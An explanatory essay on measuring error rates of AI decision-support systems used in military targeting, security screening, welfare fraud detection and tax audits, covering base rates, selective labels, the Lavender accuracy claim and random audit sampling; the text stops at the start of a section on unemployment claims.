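# Evaluating high-stakes AI decision support when outcomes are rarely checked afterwards

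## Why the errors of these systems stay hidden

An AI decision-support system sorts through large amounts of data and recommends to officials whom or what to act on. Armies use them to choose targets, aviation and border agencies to pick out travelers who may be dangerous, and welfare agencies to find claims that may be fraudulent. A flag is an output that marks a person, object or claim for action. The deploying institution is the army, agency or company that uses the system and acts on its flags.

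Somebody has to compare the flags with the facts to learn how often they are wrong. A weather service gets the facts the next day without extra work. A commander who approves a strike may never find out who was in the building, and a welfare agency does not know whether a claim it never examined was honest. Any error rate for such a system therefore depends on which cases somebody checked and how they checked them.

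### From data to consequence

The US military's Maven Smart System, a targeting system built by Palantir, combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, and electronic communications (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). It flags targets in a ranked list and suggests which unit should attack and with what weapon. An officer reviews each entry and approves or rejects it. If the officer approves, a strike follows. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war against Iran, and Maven helped identify the top-priority ones.

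A threat-assessment system takes in data about people, such as travel records or social media posts, and flags those who match a pattern. An officer then searches the person or reviews the file, which can lead to a pat-down, refusal of entry or detention. *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has matched passengers against rules that its analysts draw from intelligence, such as a certain age range on flights from a certain country. Analysts write these rules by hand, but the problem of measuring their errors is the same as for a trained model. The Department of Homeland Security's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) lists a border-control tool that scans social media for threats, and describes its output as never the sole basis for a decision.

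A fraud-flagging system compares what claimants report with other records, such as their earnings, and flags claims that do not match. A caseworker should then decide whether the mismatch is fraud, but Michigan's unemployment agency left out that step between 2013 and 2015, according to *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026). A claimant judged to have committed fraud may lose the benefit and have to repay it with penalties, which in Michigan reached four times the original sum.

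An officer's approval is weak evidence that a flag was right, because the officer often sees only what the system displays. The International Committee of the Red Cross also warns in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI that people may rely too heavily on such output.

### The error measures in one table

The ground truth is the fact the flag is meant to indicate, such as whether the claim was fraudulent. A reference check is a procedure for establishing the ground truth, such as an interview or a search of bank records. Reference checks can be wrong, but we assume for now that they are always right.

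Take an agency with 100,000 claims, of which 2 percent are fraudulent. Its system catches 80 percent of the frauds and wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest claims.

| | Fraudulent | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Four measures follow from these counts:

- The base rate is the share of all cases in which the condition sought is present: 2,000 of 100,000, or 2 percent.
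- Precision is the share of flagged cases that the system flagged correctly: 1,600 of 6,500, or about 25 percent.
- The false positive rate is the share of cases without the condition that the system flags anyway: 4,900 of 98,000, or 5 percent.
- The miss rate is the share of cases with the condition that the system fails to flag: 400 of 2,000, or 20 percent.

The system treats 94,700 of the 100,000 claims correctly, so its vendor can truthfully call it 95 percent accurate, even though three in four of its flags are wrong. The accuracy figure is high mostly because it includes the 93,100 honest claims that the system did not flag. By the same measure, a program that flagged nothing would be 98 percent accurate.

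The false positive rate is also easy to confuse with the share of flags that are wrong, because both count the same 4,900 people. Dividing them by all honest claimants gives the false positive rate of 5 percent, which is an honest claimant's risk of being accused. A caseworker reviewing a flagged file needs the share of flags that are wrong, which is 75 percent because it divides the same people by all flags.

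The link between the two runs through the base rate. Write *b* for the base rate, *c* for the share of true cases that the system catches (one minus the miss rate) and *f* for the false positive rate:

precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

A system's precision, the share of its flagged cases that have the condition, falls as the condition becomes rarer, even if the system itself doesn't change. If it flags 80 percent of cases with the condition (*c*) and 5 percent of cases without it (*f*), its precision is 94 percent when half of all cases have the condition, 64 percent when a tenth do, and 1.6 percent when one in a thousand does.

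Security screening is at the bottom of that range. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) considers a hypothetical lie detector more accurate than any real one was likely to be in the field. Among 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, between 83 and 98 percent of those who failed the test would be guilty, depending on the threshold examiners set. Among 10,000 security employees, ten of them spies, between 95 and 99.5 percent of those who failed would be innocent. Changing the threshold does not solve this, because at a given level of accuracy, reducing misses always increases false alarms. For programs that search phone records and social networks for terrorist plots, Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* cites security expert Bruce Schneier's rough estimate of tens of millions of false alarms for each real threat.

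Two percent is a plausible order of magnitude for welfare fraud. In Great Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions' *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that overpayments due to fraud make up 2.2 percent of benefit spending, based on a sample of claims that a specialist team checked. This is a share of money rather than of claims, and it includes cases in which the team only suspected intent. The rate is 6.8 percent for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, but close to zero for the state pension. If the same percentages applied to claims, the system in the table would have a precision of about 54 percent on Universal Credit, and nearly all its flags on pensions would be wrong.

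Few institutions have even that much information. The National Research Council noted that nobody ever knows the actual base rate in a screening program, though one can often set rough limits on it.

### Four ways the truth goes missing

Completing the table requires knowing the truth about both flagged and unflagged cases. The simplest reason this information is missing is that nobody checks, which is typical of threat assessment. By 2019 the TSA had been using its rules for flagging passengers for nine years without a comprehensive measure of whether they worked, and officials told GAO that effectiveness was difficult to measure. They had tried one method, counting the flagged passengers who were later added to the government's terrorist watchlist. The count left out 93 percent of the rules. The officials also had no comparable rate for unflagged passengers, so they could not tell whether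 the result was high or low. Yet the agency had access to the results of its own searches and to reports from air marshals who had watched flagged passengers in flight. After GAO's audit, the agency developed a measure, which it began applying to one group of rules, called Quiet Skies, in 2020 and to the rest in 2023.

When Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem ended Quiet Skies in June 2025, she said it had failed to stop a single terrorist attack, the Washington Examiner reported. That doesn't tell us the program's error rate, because attackers are so rare that a good system and a useless one could both go many years without stopping any.

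Fraud agencies mostly check the claims their systems have flagged, because that is where they expect to recover money. They therefore have selective labels, meaning that outcomes are recorded only for cases that an earlier decision singled out. Gilman cites a review of more than 22,000 of Michigan's automated fraud findings, 93 percent of which turned out not to involve fraud. Precision was therefore 7 percent for the reviewed findings, but the review can't be used to estimate how many frauds the system missed. This gap in the data becomes harder to see if the institution counts every unchecked case as a negative. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes this practice in medical data, where researchers often define patients without a test result as healthy. In the 100,000-claim example, the 400 missed frauds would be recorded as honest claims, so the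 miss rate would appear to be zero and the base rate 1.6 percent.

Acting on a system's output sometimes makes it impossible to check whether the output was correct. A strike destroys evidence. There was a fact about whether the man in the car was a combatant, but after the missile hits nobody can question him, and his phone and papers may have burned. Detention prevents the predicted event itself. If a judge detains a defendant whom a risk score marks as likely to flee, nobody will learn whether the defendant would have fled, a problem that *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) examines in bail decisions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes more generally between a truth that exists for everyone but stays hidden and one that comes about only if the decision goes a certain way. An investigator with enough access might still recover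 a hidden truth, but if the outcome never came about, an evaluator has to rely on judgement. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses medical experts' estimates of what would have happened to patients after cardiac arrest, because their treatment determines whether anyone ever sees if they would have recovered.

Errors in threat assessment stay hidden whenever officials respond to a flag by restraining the person. US immigration authorities used a tool that scored people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond, and retired it in 2026, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). If officers supervise people with high scores more closely, fewer of those people will abscond, and the scores will look less accurate than they were.

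In other cases evidence survives, but the institution that acted also decides whether it made a mistake. This is typical of military targeting, and of fraud flagging when the agency that made the accusation also hears the first objection. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn* that the number of US strikes in Iraq and Syria aided by Maven's algorithms remains classified. The US military rejected the claim of a man who survived one such strike in 2019 and never released the results of a second review. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 drew attention worldwide, but in May Klare could still report only that AI's role was unclear.

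An institution can also keep its count of errors low without ruling on anything. Michigan's agency often sent its fraud notices to the wrong address, and most of the accused learned of the finding after the deadline for appeal had passed. A count of successful appeals would therefore have made the system look far better than it was. Institutions may also control what goes on the public record. US federal rules require testing and monitoring for "high-impact" uses of AI, and the Department of Homeland Security has more than 50 of these. In July 2026, FedScoop found that the department's border agency had moved one system out of that category without giving a reason and erased the safeguard entries it had already filled in.

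### What an evaluator can estimate in each situation

How much each gap matters depends on which quantity the evaluator wants to estimate. In the earlier example of 100,000 cases, an evaluator might see only part of the table and assume only that at most 10 percent of cases have the condition. The evaluator can then calculate bounds, which are the lowest and highest error rates compatible with the data and that assumption.

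| What the evaluator has | Precision | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the number of flags, because nobody looked | 0–100% | 0–7.2% | 0–100% |
| The truth about flagged cases only | 24.6% | 5.0–5.4% | 0–84% |
| The truth about unflagged cases only, because the action prevented the outcome in the rest | 0–100% | 0–6.5% | 5.8–100% |
| The institution's admission that 1,000 flags were wrong, and no other check | 0–85% | 1.1–7.2% | 0–100% |

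The false positive rate is low in every row, even when nobody has checked any cases. Because the system flags few cases and most people are honest, it can flag only a small share of honest people. An institution can therefore quote a reassuring false positive rate without knowing whether its flags are right.

Cases that nobody has checked usually still have a correct answer, so an evaluator can estimate every measure in the table with a random audit. The audit draws cases at random, with known probabilities, from both the flagged and unflagged groups and gives each one a reference check. Even without an audit, an outside estimate of the base rate puts an upper limit on precision. If the base rate is 2 percent of 100,000 cases, at most 2,000 of the 6,500 flags can be right, and precision cannot exceed 31 percent.

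An evaluator who checks only flagged cases can estimate precision and, if the condition is rare, the false positive rate. The miss rate remains almost unknown until somebody examines unflagged cases or supplies a trustworthy base rate. In this example, a base rate of 2 percent would mean 2,000 frauds. The system caught 1,600, so it would have missed 400, or 20 percent.

Detention decisions reverse the pattern. The evaluator can count the misses, because people the system did not flag remain free to flee or offend, but cannot measure precision without further assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out those assumptions. A single estimate requires that the recorded data account for who was detained, and that people of every recorded description had some chance of going free. If the judge also acted on information missing from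 the data, the evaluator gets a range. The second condition fails if an institution detains everyone the system flags.

Evaluators have less evidence about strikes. No army has a list of all the combatants it failed to flag, so evaluators cannot in practice estimate the miss rate. Witnesses, wreckage and the military's own admissions can establish a minimum number of wrong flags, which sets an upper limit on precision, as in the last row of the table. This limit is valid only if those findings of error are correct and the evaluator knows how many flags led to strikes.

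## Deciding what counts as an error, and who decides

The 100,000 claims in the earlier example came already sorted into fraudulent and honest ones. With real claims somebody has to do the sorting, and the result depends on four choices:

- The unit is what the evaluator counts. A claimant who misreports the same wage ten weeks in a row is one person but ten weekly claims.
- The condition is the fact that makes a flag correct. An overpaid claimant may have lied or misread the form, and a man who works for Hamas may be a fighter or a police officer.
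- The standard of proof is how sure a checker must be before recording the condition as present. It includes a rule for cases that stay unclear.
- The labeller is the person or body that makes this decision.

Changing any of these can change the error rate, even when the system flags exactly the same people. The "90 percent accuracy" of Lavender, a system that Israel's military used in Gaza, shows how large the change can be.

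### What the Lavender check measured

Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers described the Lavender system in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). By their account, it rated almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and officers chose the rating above which a person became a potential target. At its peak, the list of potential targets held 37,000 people, most of them supposedly junior members of Hamas.

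About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had flagged. They found it was right about a person's "affiliation with Hamas" in 90 percent of cases, and the army then approved its lists for general use. From then on, reviewing an alleged junior militant took about 20 seconds. The reviewer only checked that the target was a man, because the army assumed the armed groups had no women in their ranks. This check could catch an error only when the person flagged was a woman.

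Because the sample was random, it can be used to estimate Lavender's precision. Suppose the staff checked 300 people and found that Lavender was right about 270, or 90 percent. The standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300), or 1.7 percentage points, and a 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 86 to 93 percent. With 500 people it would run from 87 to 92 percent. A larger sample would have changed little, so the serious doubts about the figure are not about sample size.

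If the interval for 300 people held for all 37,000 flags, between 2,600 and 5,100 of them would be wrong. Emelie Andersin, a legal scholar, reasons similarly in the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* and concludes that Lavender may have misidentified thousands of civilians. But the list kept changing. A senior officer whom the magazine calls B. said that the army attacked people with lower ratings on days without enough targets. If people with lower ratings are less likely to be militants, precision falls as the list grows. For example, if Lavender were right about 90 percent of its top 20,000 people but only 60 percent of the next 17,000, precision for the whole list would be 76 percent.

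This check covered only flagged cases, so it can't establish the miss rate unless the evaluator also has a count of all the militants in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that the army later had a list of 47,653 people whom it considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. If that list was complete, and if 90 percent of Lavender's 37,000 flags matched names on it, the miss rate was about 30 percent. Neither assumption is safe, because the count of 47,653 dates from May 2025, long after the check, and the two lists may define a militant differently.

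### Affiliated with Hamas, or a lawful target

+972 Magazine says in one passage that 90 percent of flagged people were affiliated with Hamas, and in another that the remaining 10 percent did not belong to its military wing. These conditions differ because Hamas also ran Gaza's government, including its police. The officers listed police and civil defence workers among the people Lavender flagged by mistake, along with militants' relatives and people who shared a militant's name.

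The difference can be large. Suppose the sample of 300 people consisted of 210 who clearly belonged to the military wing, 25 who probably did, 35 police or civil defence workers, and 30 people with no link to Hamas. These numbers are invented, but they fit the reported result.

| What makes a flag correct | Correct flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Any affiliation with Hamas, including probable cases | 270 | 90% |
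| Membership of the military wing, including probable cases | 235 | 78% |
| Membership of the military wing, clear cases only | 210 | 70% |

Rules published by Israel's military, the IDF (2024), allow officers to target members of an organized armed group and people who take a direct part in hostilities. Some people outside the military wing are lawful targets under this test, while some members, such as a fighter who has surrendered, are not. Andersin notes in a Lieber Institute article that recognizing a person does not establish their legal status. Human Rights Watch adds that the laws of war presume people to be civilians, whereas a suspicion score reverses that presumption. Under the legal presumption, the 25 probable cases count as errors unless further evidence settles them.

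It also matters who decided what "affiliated" meant. Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, was trained on data about people the military already suspected and a large unlabelled population. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that the team used "Hamas operative" loosely, and that the training data included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. If the staff who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted a flagged civil defence worker as a correct identification, and their check would have measured how well Lavender reproduced the army's labels, including the mistaken ones.

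B. said that the definition also changed during the war and was at times broad enough to include police officers and civil defence workers. A broader definition puts more civilians on the list and counts them as correct flags. Measured precision could therefore have stayed at 90 percent while the share of fighters on the list fell.

Fraud agencies face the same problem with intent. If 60 of 100 flagged claims led to overpayments, but only 20 of the claimants lied, the system's precision is 60 percent for overpayment and 20 percent for fraud. An agency that leaves out intent, as Michigan's did, can present the 60 percent figure as the system's precision for fraud.

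### From a correct flag to a correct strike

The sample check assessed each flagged person rather than each strike. A strike on a house can go wrong even if the flagged person is a militant. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant gave his phone to a son, brother or other man, whom the army then bombed at home with his family. A checker who looked up the militant's name would have found a member of Hamas and marked the flag as correct.

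The army also used a tracking tool called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted officers when a target entered his family home. +972 Magazine's sources said the target was sometimes not inside when the bomb fell, because officers had not verified his location in real time. Human Rights Watch considers phone location data too inexact to establish that a particular person is in a given place at a given time. If 90 percent of flags were right, and the target was at home in 80 percent of strikes whether or not the flag was right, a correctly flagged person would have been at home in only 72 percent of strikes.

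The result changes again if the evaluator counts each person killed. One officer gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. If the strike kills everyone, 9 percent of the dead are militants, even though the flag and the address were right. The sources said the army at first accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. An evaluator has to count those deaths, but they reflect the army's policy on civilian harm rather than the accuracy of its flags.

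"Targets" are an even less clear unit, because under the military's rules a target can be a person or an object. An error rate per target would therefore mix mistakes about people with mistakes about objects. The military says it struck about 65,000 targets in Gaza in three years, according to Israel National News' *IDF transforms operations, expands reserves, implements sweeping reforms post-Oct. 7* (2026).

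### The military's reply

The Israeli military rejects the officers' account. In a statement printed in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said that it uses no AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict who is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied that it was a list of confirmed targets. In its own longer account, updated in October 2026, the military says that before a strike, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorized intelligence officer must approve the target, and a commander must decide whether to attack.

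Part of this denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 talk in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a tool "for finding new terrorists". According to Human Rights Watch, the tool rates people by their suspected association with a militant group. Both accounts of the 20-second reviews may be right, since the military describes its rules and the officers described what people did. Logs of how long reviewers spent on each person and which files they opened could settle this.

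The 90 percent figure also means different things under the two accounts. If analysts investigated every name independently, the figure is the precision of a list of leads, and the strikes have a separate error rate. If reviewers approved nearly everyone on the list, its errors carried over into the strikes. The IDF says its tools reduce the risk of errors, but its account includes no error rate for either stage.

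In its statement to The Guardian, the military also said that commanders judge whether civilian harm from a strike is proportionate using the information they have beforehand, "not on the basis of its results in hindsight". This is a reasonable test of a commander's conduct, but it can't show whether a flag was right. If officers had good reason to mistake a baker for a militant, the strike may have been lawful even though the flag was wrong. An institution that counts only unlawful or careless decisions as mistakes will report fewer errors than its system made.

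### Labels given after death

After an attack, the army also decides how to label the people it killed. If it labels them "militant" by default, wrong flags will appear correct. Israel's counts of militants killed in Gaza rose and fell during the war, although the true total could only rise. The table draws on +972 Magazine's report on the casualty database and Greenwood's (2024) report on a classified briefing at the army's Southern Command.

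| Date | Militants killed | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 7,860 | Military assessment for the government |
| August 2024 | 17,000 | Army announcement |
| September 2024 | 17,000, of whom 10,000 identified | Southern Command briefing |
| October 2024 | 14,000 "with high probability" | Army figure |
| January 2025 | 20,000 | Chief of staff's retirement speech |
| May 2025 | 8,900 | Names in the military intelligence database |

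The army considered 7,330 of the 8,900 deaths in the database certain and 1,570 probable. A source familiar with the database told +972 Magazine that every certain death has a specific piece of intelligence attached. Another source said that the early counts had relied on commanders reporting how many "terrorists" they had killed. An intelligence analyst had therefore replaced the field commander as the person who labelled the dead, and the standard of proof had risen from the commander's word to evidence about a named person. Even so, Southern Command treated 10,000 deaths as confirmed in 2024, more than the total named in the database eight months later, and the published figures don't show why.

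Kubovich's (2024) report for the newspaper Haaretz, *‘No Civilians–Everyone’s a Terrorist’*, describes how such labels arose on the ground. Soldiers are supposed to photograph bodies when possible, collect details and send them to intelligence officers for verification. An officer in the command of Division 252 said that after the military announced it had killed more than 200 militants, this procedure confirmed only ten as known Hamas operatives. The others were not necessarily civilians, because intelligence may have had no file on some fighters. The share of militants could be anywhere from about 5 to 100 percent, but the announcement presented 100 percent as fact.

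Other soldiers described a rule that anyone who crossed an unmarked line near the Netzarim corridor, a military zone across Gaza, was a "terrorist". Under that rule, killing someone who crossed the line could not count as an error. After one shooting, soldiers learned within hours that the dead boy, who was about 16, had not been a Hamas operative. Their battalion commander congratulated them that evening on killing a terrorist. The military rejected the accusations reported in Haaretz. AFP covered the dispute in *Israel media report accuses troops of indiscriminate killing of Gaza civilians* but had not independently verified the accusations.

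### Why 83 percent is not the system's error rate

+972 Magazine, its sister publication Local Call and The Guardian compared the 8,900 named militants with the roughly 53,000 deaths that Gaza's health ministry had recorded by May 2025. By that comparison, 17 percent of the dead were militants and 83 percent were civilians. Counting only the militants whose deaths were certain raises the civilian share to 86 percent.

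Neither number is an error rate for Lavender. The 53,000 deaths come from the whole war, including ground fighting and strikes in which AI may have played no part. They also include bystanders. If Lavender flagged only militants, and each strike killed one of them and five civilians nearby, 83 percent of the dead would be civilians even though the system's precision was 100 percent.

The calculation also treats every dead person who is missing from the database as a civilian. According to the intelligence sources, the database leaves out fighters whom the army couldn't identify by name, and people who fought without belonging to Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Counting them as militants would lower the civilian share, but the health ministry's total probably leaves out many deaths, which could raise the share. The "at least" in the article's headline is therefore too strong. The army's field reports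 instead treated unidentified dead people as militants. With the chief of staff's figure of 20,000 militants, the civilian share of the same 53,000 deaths would be 62 percent.

The military gave two different responses to these findings. In late July 2025 it told +972 Magazine and Local Call that counting dead militants was a complex process that drew on many intelligence sources, and did not dispute the numbers. Three weeks later, after The Guardian asked about the same data, the military said it wanted to "rephrase" its reply, and now called the figures incorrect and said they did not reflect the data in its systems. It did not say which figures were wrong or offer others, and a spokesperson had no immediate answer when the journalists asked why the replies differed.

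Fabian reports in *IDF believes 70,000 Gazans killed in war, as claimed by Hamas* that a senior military official accepted in January 2026 that about 70,000 Gazans had died. The official said the military was still reviewing how many of them had belonged to armed groups. According to Al-Monitor (2026), the military then said the published details were not official data. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF killed over 400 Hamas, Palestinian Islamic Jihad terrorists since October* found that by July neither the military nor the government had released comprehensive figures on militants killed.

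### Writing the definition down first

An evaluator can avoid much of this confusion by writing down and dating the definition of an error before anyone draws a sample or sees a result. If the institution later broadens the condition or lowers the threshold, the old error rate no longer applies and the evaluator has to repeat the check. The standard of proof may be "more likely than not", which the US military uses to decide whether a civilian casualty report is credible, or something stricter. It helps to have two labellers work separately, because their disagreements show where the definition is still vague. A completed form might look like this:

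| Item | Targeting system | Fraud system |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One flagged person | One flagged claim |
| Condition | On the day of the flag, the person belonged to the armed wing or took a direct part in hostilities | The claimant knowingly gave false information and received money because of it |
| Standard of proof | More likely than not, with the evidence on file | More likely than not, with separate evidence of intent |
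| Unclear cases | Count them once as correct and once as wrong, and report both rates | Same |
| Labellers | Two analysts from outside the targeting unit who cannot see the rating | Two caseworkers who cannot see the system's score |
| Evidence | Include sources that the system did not use | Include the employer's records and the claimant's explanation |
| System | Version, threshold and date of the list | Version, threshold and claim period |
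| Count separately | Wrong house, absent target, bystanders killed | Honest mistakes, agency errors |

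## Checking a random sample of flagged and unflagged cases

Once the definition of an error is written down, the evaluator can audit a random sample of cases. This doesn't require knowing how the system works, and the institution's choices about whom to investigate no longer affect the result.

### The procedure

1. List every case the system processed in the period, including those it did not flag. Cases missing from the list stay outside the result, such as people who were entitled to a benefit but never applied.
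2. Separate the flagged cases from the unflagged ones.
3. Draw cases from each group by lot and record each case's probability of selection. The probabilities may differ, but none may be zero.
4. Give every drawn case the same reference check. The checkers should not know which cases the system flagged, because a caseworker who knows may search harder or read an unclear wage record as fraud.
5. Weight each result by the inverse of the selection probability. If the draw takes one claim in 50, each checked claim stands for 50.

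Each checked case has a selection probability *π* and a value *y*, which is 1 if the case has the condition and 0 if it does not. The estimated number of cases with the condition is the sum of *y*/*π* over all checked cases. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is unbiased, meaning its average over all the samples the draw could have produced equals the true number.

### Auditing the 100,000 claims

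In the earlier example, the system flagged 6,500 of 100,000 claims. Suppose the agency checks 400 flagged claims and 1,000 unflagged ones.

| | Claims | Checked | Frauds found | Weight | Estimated frauds | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,500 | 400 | 98 | 16.25 | about 1,590 | 1,320–1,870 |
| Not flagged | 93,500 | 1,000 | 4 | 93.5 | about 370 | 100–950 |

Precision is 98 out of 400, or 24.5 percent. The standard error is √(0.245 × 0.755 / 400), or 2.1 percentage points, so the 95 percent margin of error is about 4 points. The estimates also give a base rate of 2.0 percent, a false positive rate of 5.0 percent and a miss rate of 19 percent, compared with true values of 2, 5 and 20 percent.

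The miss rate is much less certain than the other three. With only four frauds, the usual plus-or-minus formula is unreliable, so the evaluator has to work out which true rates could plausibly have produced four frauds in 1,000 checks. These range from 0.11 to 1.02 percent, or about 100 to 950 missed frauds, which means the system catches between about 62 and 94 percent of all fraud.

The estimates need weights because the agency checked one in 16 flagged claims but only one in 94 unflagged claims. Without weights, the 102 frauds among the 1,400 sampled claims would give a base rate of 7.3 percent, and the four of those frauds that were unflagged would give a miss rate of 4 percent. Both figures would be wrong.

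### Why misses cost so much to measure

The margin of error depends mostly on how many frauds the checkers find, and only about one in 234 unflagged claims is fraudulent. To find 100 frauds among them, the agency would have to check about 23,400 claims, a quarter of the unflagged total. It could then estimate the number of frauds it missed to within about 17 percent either way. Checking just 400 flagged claims gives the same relative margin for the number of frauds caught.

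An agency may well find no missed fraud, especially in a small sample. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* checks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. This gives the rule of three, which says that after *n* checks without an error, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. If the agency checked 1,000 of the 93,500 unflagged claims and found no fraud, there could still be about 280 frauds among the 93,500. If it checked only 300, it would have a 28 percent chance of finding nothing, even though the system had missed 400 frauds.

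Using the system's own scores to choose the sample can reduce the number of checks needed. Suppose 300 of the 400 missed frauds are among the 8,500 claims that scored just below the threshold. If the agency draws 350 of its 1,000 checks from that group and 650 from the rest, the standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from 193 to 142. A simple random sample would need about 1,850 checks to reach the same standard error. The sample still has to include low-scoring claims, because frauds of a kind the system doesn't recognize would be among them.

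Errors in the reference check also distort the results most among unflagged claims. If checkers wrongly record fraud in one honest claim out of 200, 1,000 unflagged claims will produce about five false findings on top of the four real ones, and the estimated number of missed frauds will more than double. Checking these findings a second time takes little work because there are so few.

### Random tax audits in the United States

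The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) selects most of its audits with rules, risk scores and machine-learning models. *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examined how the agency evaluates these models. A key metric is the no-change rate, the share of audits that leave the tax bill unchanged. The IRS had no process to show whether its AI models selected audits better than the methods they replaced. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the no-change rate is also the main measure for the system that selects many audits of refundable tax credits. Because this rate is roughly one minus precision, it gives an agency no information about the returns it didn't audit.

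The IRS can learn about those returns from its National Research Program, which has audited random samples since tax year 2001. GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) explains that the agency traditionally sorted returns into groups by reported income, self-employment and use of refundable credits, then picked some at random from each group. The IRS uses the results to help estimate the tax gap, the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time.

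The first sample had about 45,000 returns. From 2006 to 2015, the yearly samples had between 12,500 and 14,200. The IRS then cut them to about 4,000 in most years, citing declining resources. A cut from 14,200 to 4,000 makes margins of error almost twice as wide. The number of sampled returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a payment to low- and middle-income workers, fell from more than 2,500 to fewer than 500. TIGTA (2025) reported that the smaller sample had made the estimated rate of improper payments less precise.

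Sampling error matters when comparing results from different years. According to *Internal Revenue Service - Earned Income Tax Credit*, a federal page on payment accuracy, the share of the credit paid correctly fell from 72.7 percent in fiscal year 2024 to 67.3 percent in 2025. If each figure came from a simple random sample of 500 returns, the margin of error on the difference would be almost 6 points, so the 5.4-point drop could be due to chance.

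The IRS now also uses AI to draw the random sample. In tax year 2021, it took 1,500 returns at random from groups that its models had formed, and every return had some chance of selection. It chose another 2,500 because the models predicted that an audit would change the tax by a large amount. The first sample can represent all taxpayers, but the second can do so only if the IRS knows each return's selection probability and weights by it. The agency dropped its traditional method after 2019, before evaluating the new one. By August 2025 it had completed much of the documentation GAO had asked for, but work on a process for validating the models was on hold.

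The published results are now old. Johnson, in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, reports that the update due in fall 2025 was still overdue in 2026. The most recent projection, a tax gap of $696 billion for tax year 2022, is based on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. Johnson, who started the agency's current research program, adds that the IRS's chief executive has questioned how useful the estimates are. The agency also has fewer people to do the audits, because one in four revenue agents left between January and May 2025, according to Holtzblatt (2026) in *The State of Federal Tax Administration in 2026*. Holtzblatt expects no reliable data on compliance with the new deductions for tips and overtime until after those deductions expire at the end of 2028.

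### What random audits revealed about race

In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (2024), Elzayn, Smith and colleagues used the random audits to study how the IRS selects taxpayers to audit. The Stanford-led team had about 148 million returns for tax year 2014, the results of 780,627 ordinary audits, and 71,878 random audits from 2010 to 2014.

The IRS does not record race, so the team estimated each taxpayer's probability of being Black from names and neighborhood. It then calculated the gap in audit rates in two ways. The first method weights each taxpayer by that probability, and it understates the gap if the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often than others with the same estimated probability. The second fits a straight line to audit rates against the probability, and it overstates the gap if audit rates rise with the probability even among people of the same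 race. Both conditions held among about 2.5 million taxpayers whom the team matched to North Carolina voter records, which list race. The two results therefore serve as lower and upper bounds, which means the IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of others.

This part of the study did not need random audits, but explaining the gap did. Black taxpayers might simply have underreported more tax. To test this among EITC claimants, the team had to compare people who had underreported similar amounts:

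P(audit | race, amount) = P(amount | audit, race) × P(audit | race) / P(amount | race)

Ordinary audits and the full set of returns supply the two terms in the numerator. The denominator is the share of all claimants of a given race who underreported a given amount. Only random audits can supply it, because it includes claimants whom the IRS never suspected. The calculation showed that the IRS audited Black claimants more often at every level of underreporting.

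The team then treated the randomly audited claimants as the whole population and tested other ways of choosing 1.45 percent of them, the actual audit rate. The table shows the share of each group that each method would audit, using the estimator that gives the smaller racial gap.

| Whom the agency audits | Black claimants | Other claimants |
|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection | 3.00% | 1.04% |
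| Highest predicted overclaims of refundable credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Highest actual overclaims of refundable credits | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Highest predicted underreporting of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Highest actual underreporting of any kind | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The direction of the racial gap depends on what the agency looks for. Overclaimed credits often involve a child who does not meet the rules, an error that was more common on Black claimants' returns. The largest sums of unpaid tax came from people who hid business income, who were disproportionately not Black. Selecting returns by predicted underreporting of any kind would also find more money, an average of $10,164 per audited return, compared with $5,952 when selecting by predicted credit overclaims. Ordinary audits couldn't have shown this, because the IRS had mostly chosen those returns to look for credit errors. The real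 selection program is confidential, so a simulated one stands in for it, though it produced a similar racial gap.

### Random checks of unemployment claims

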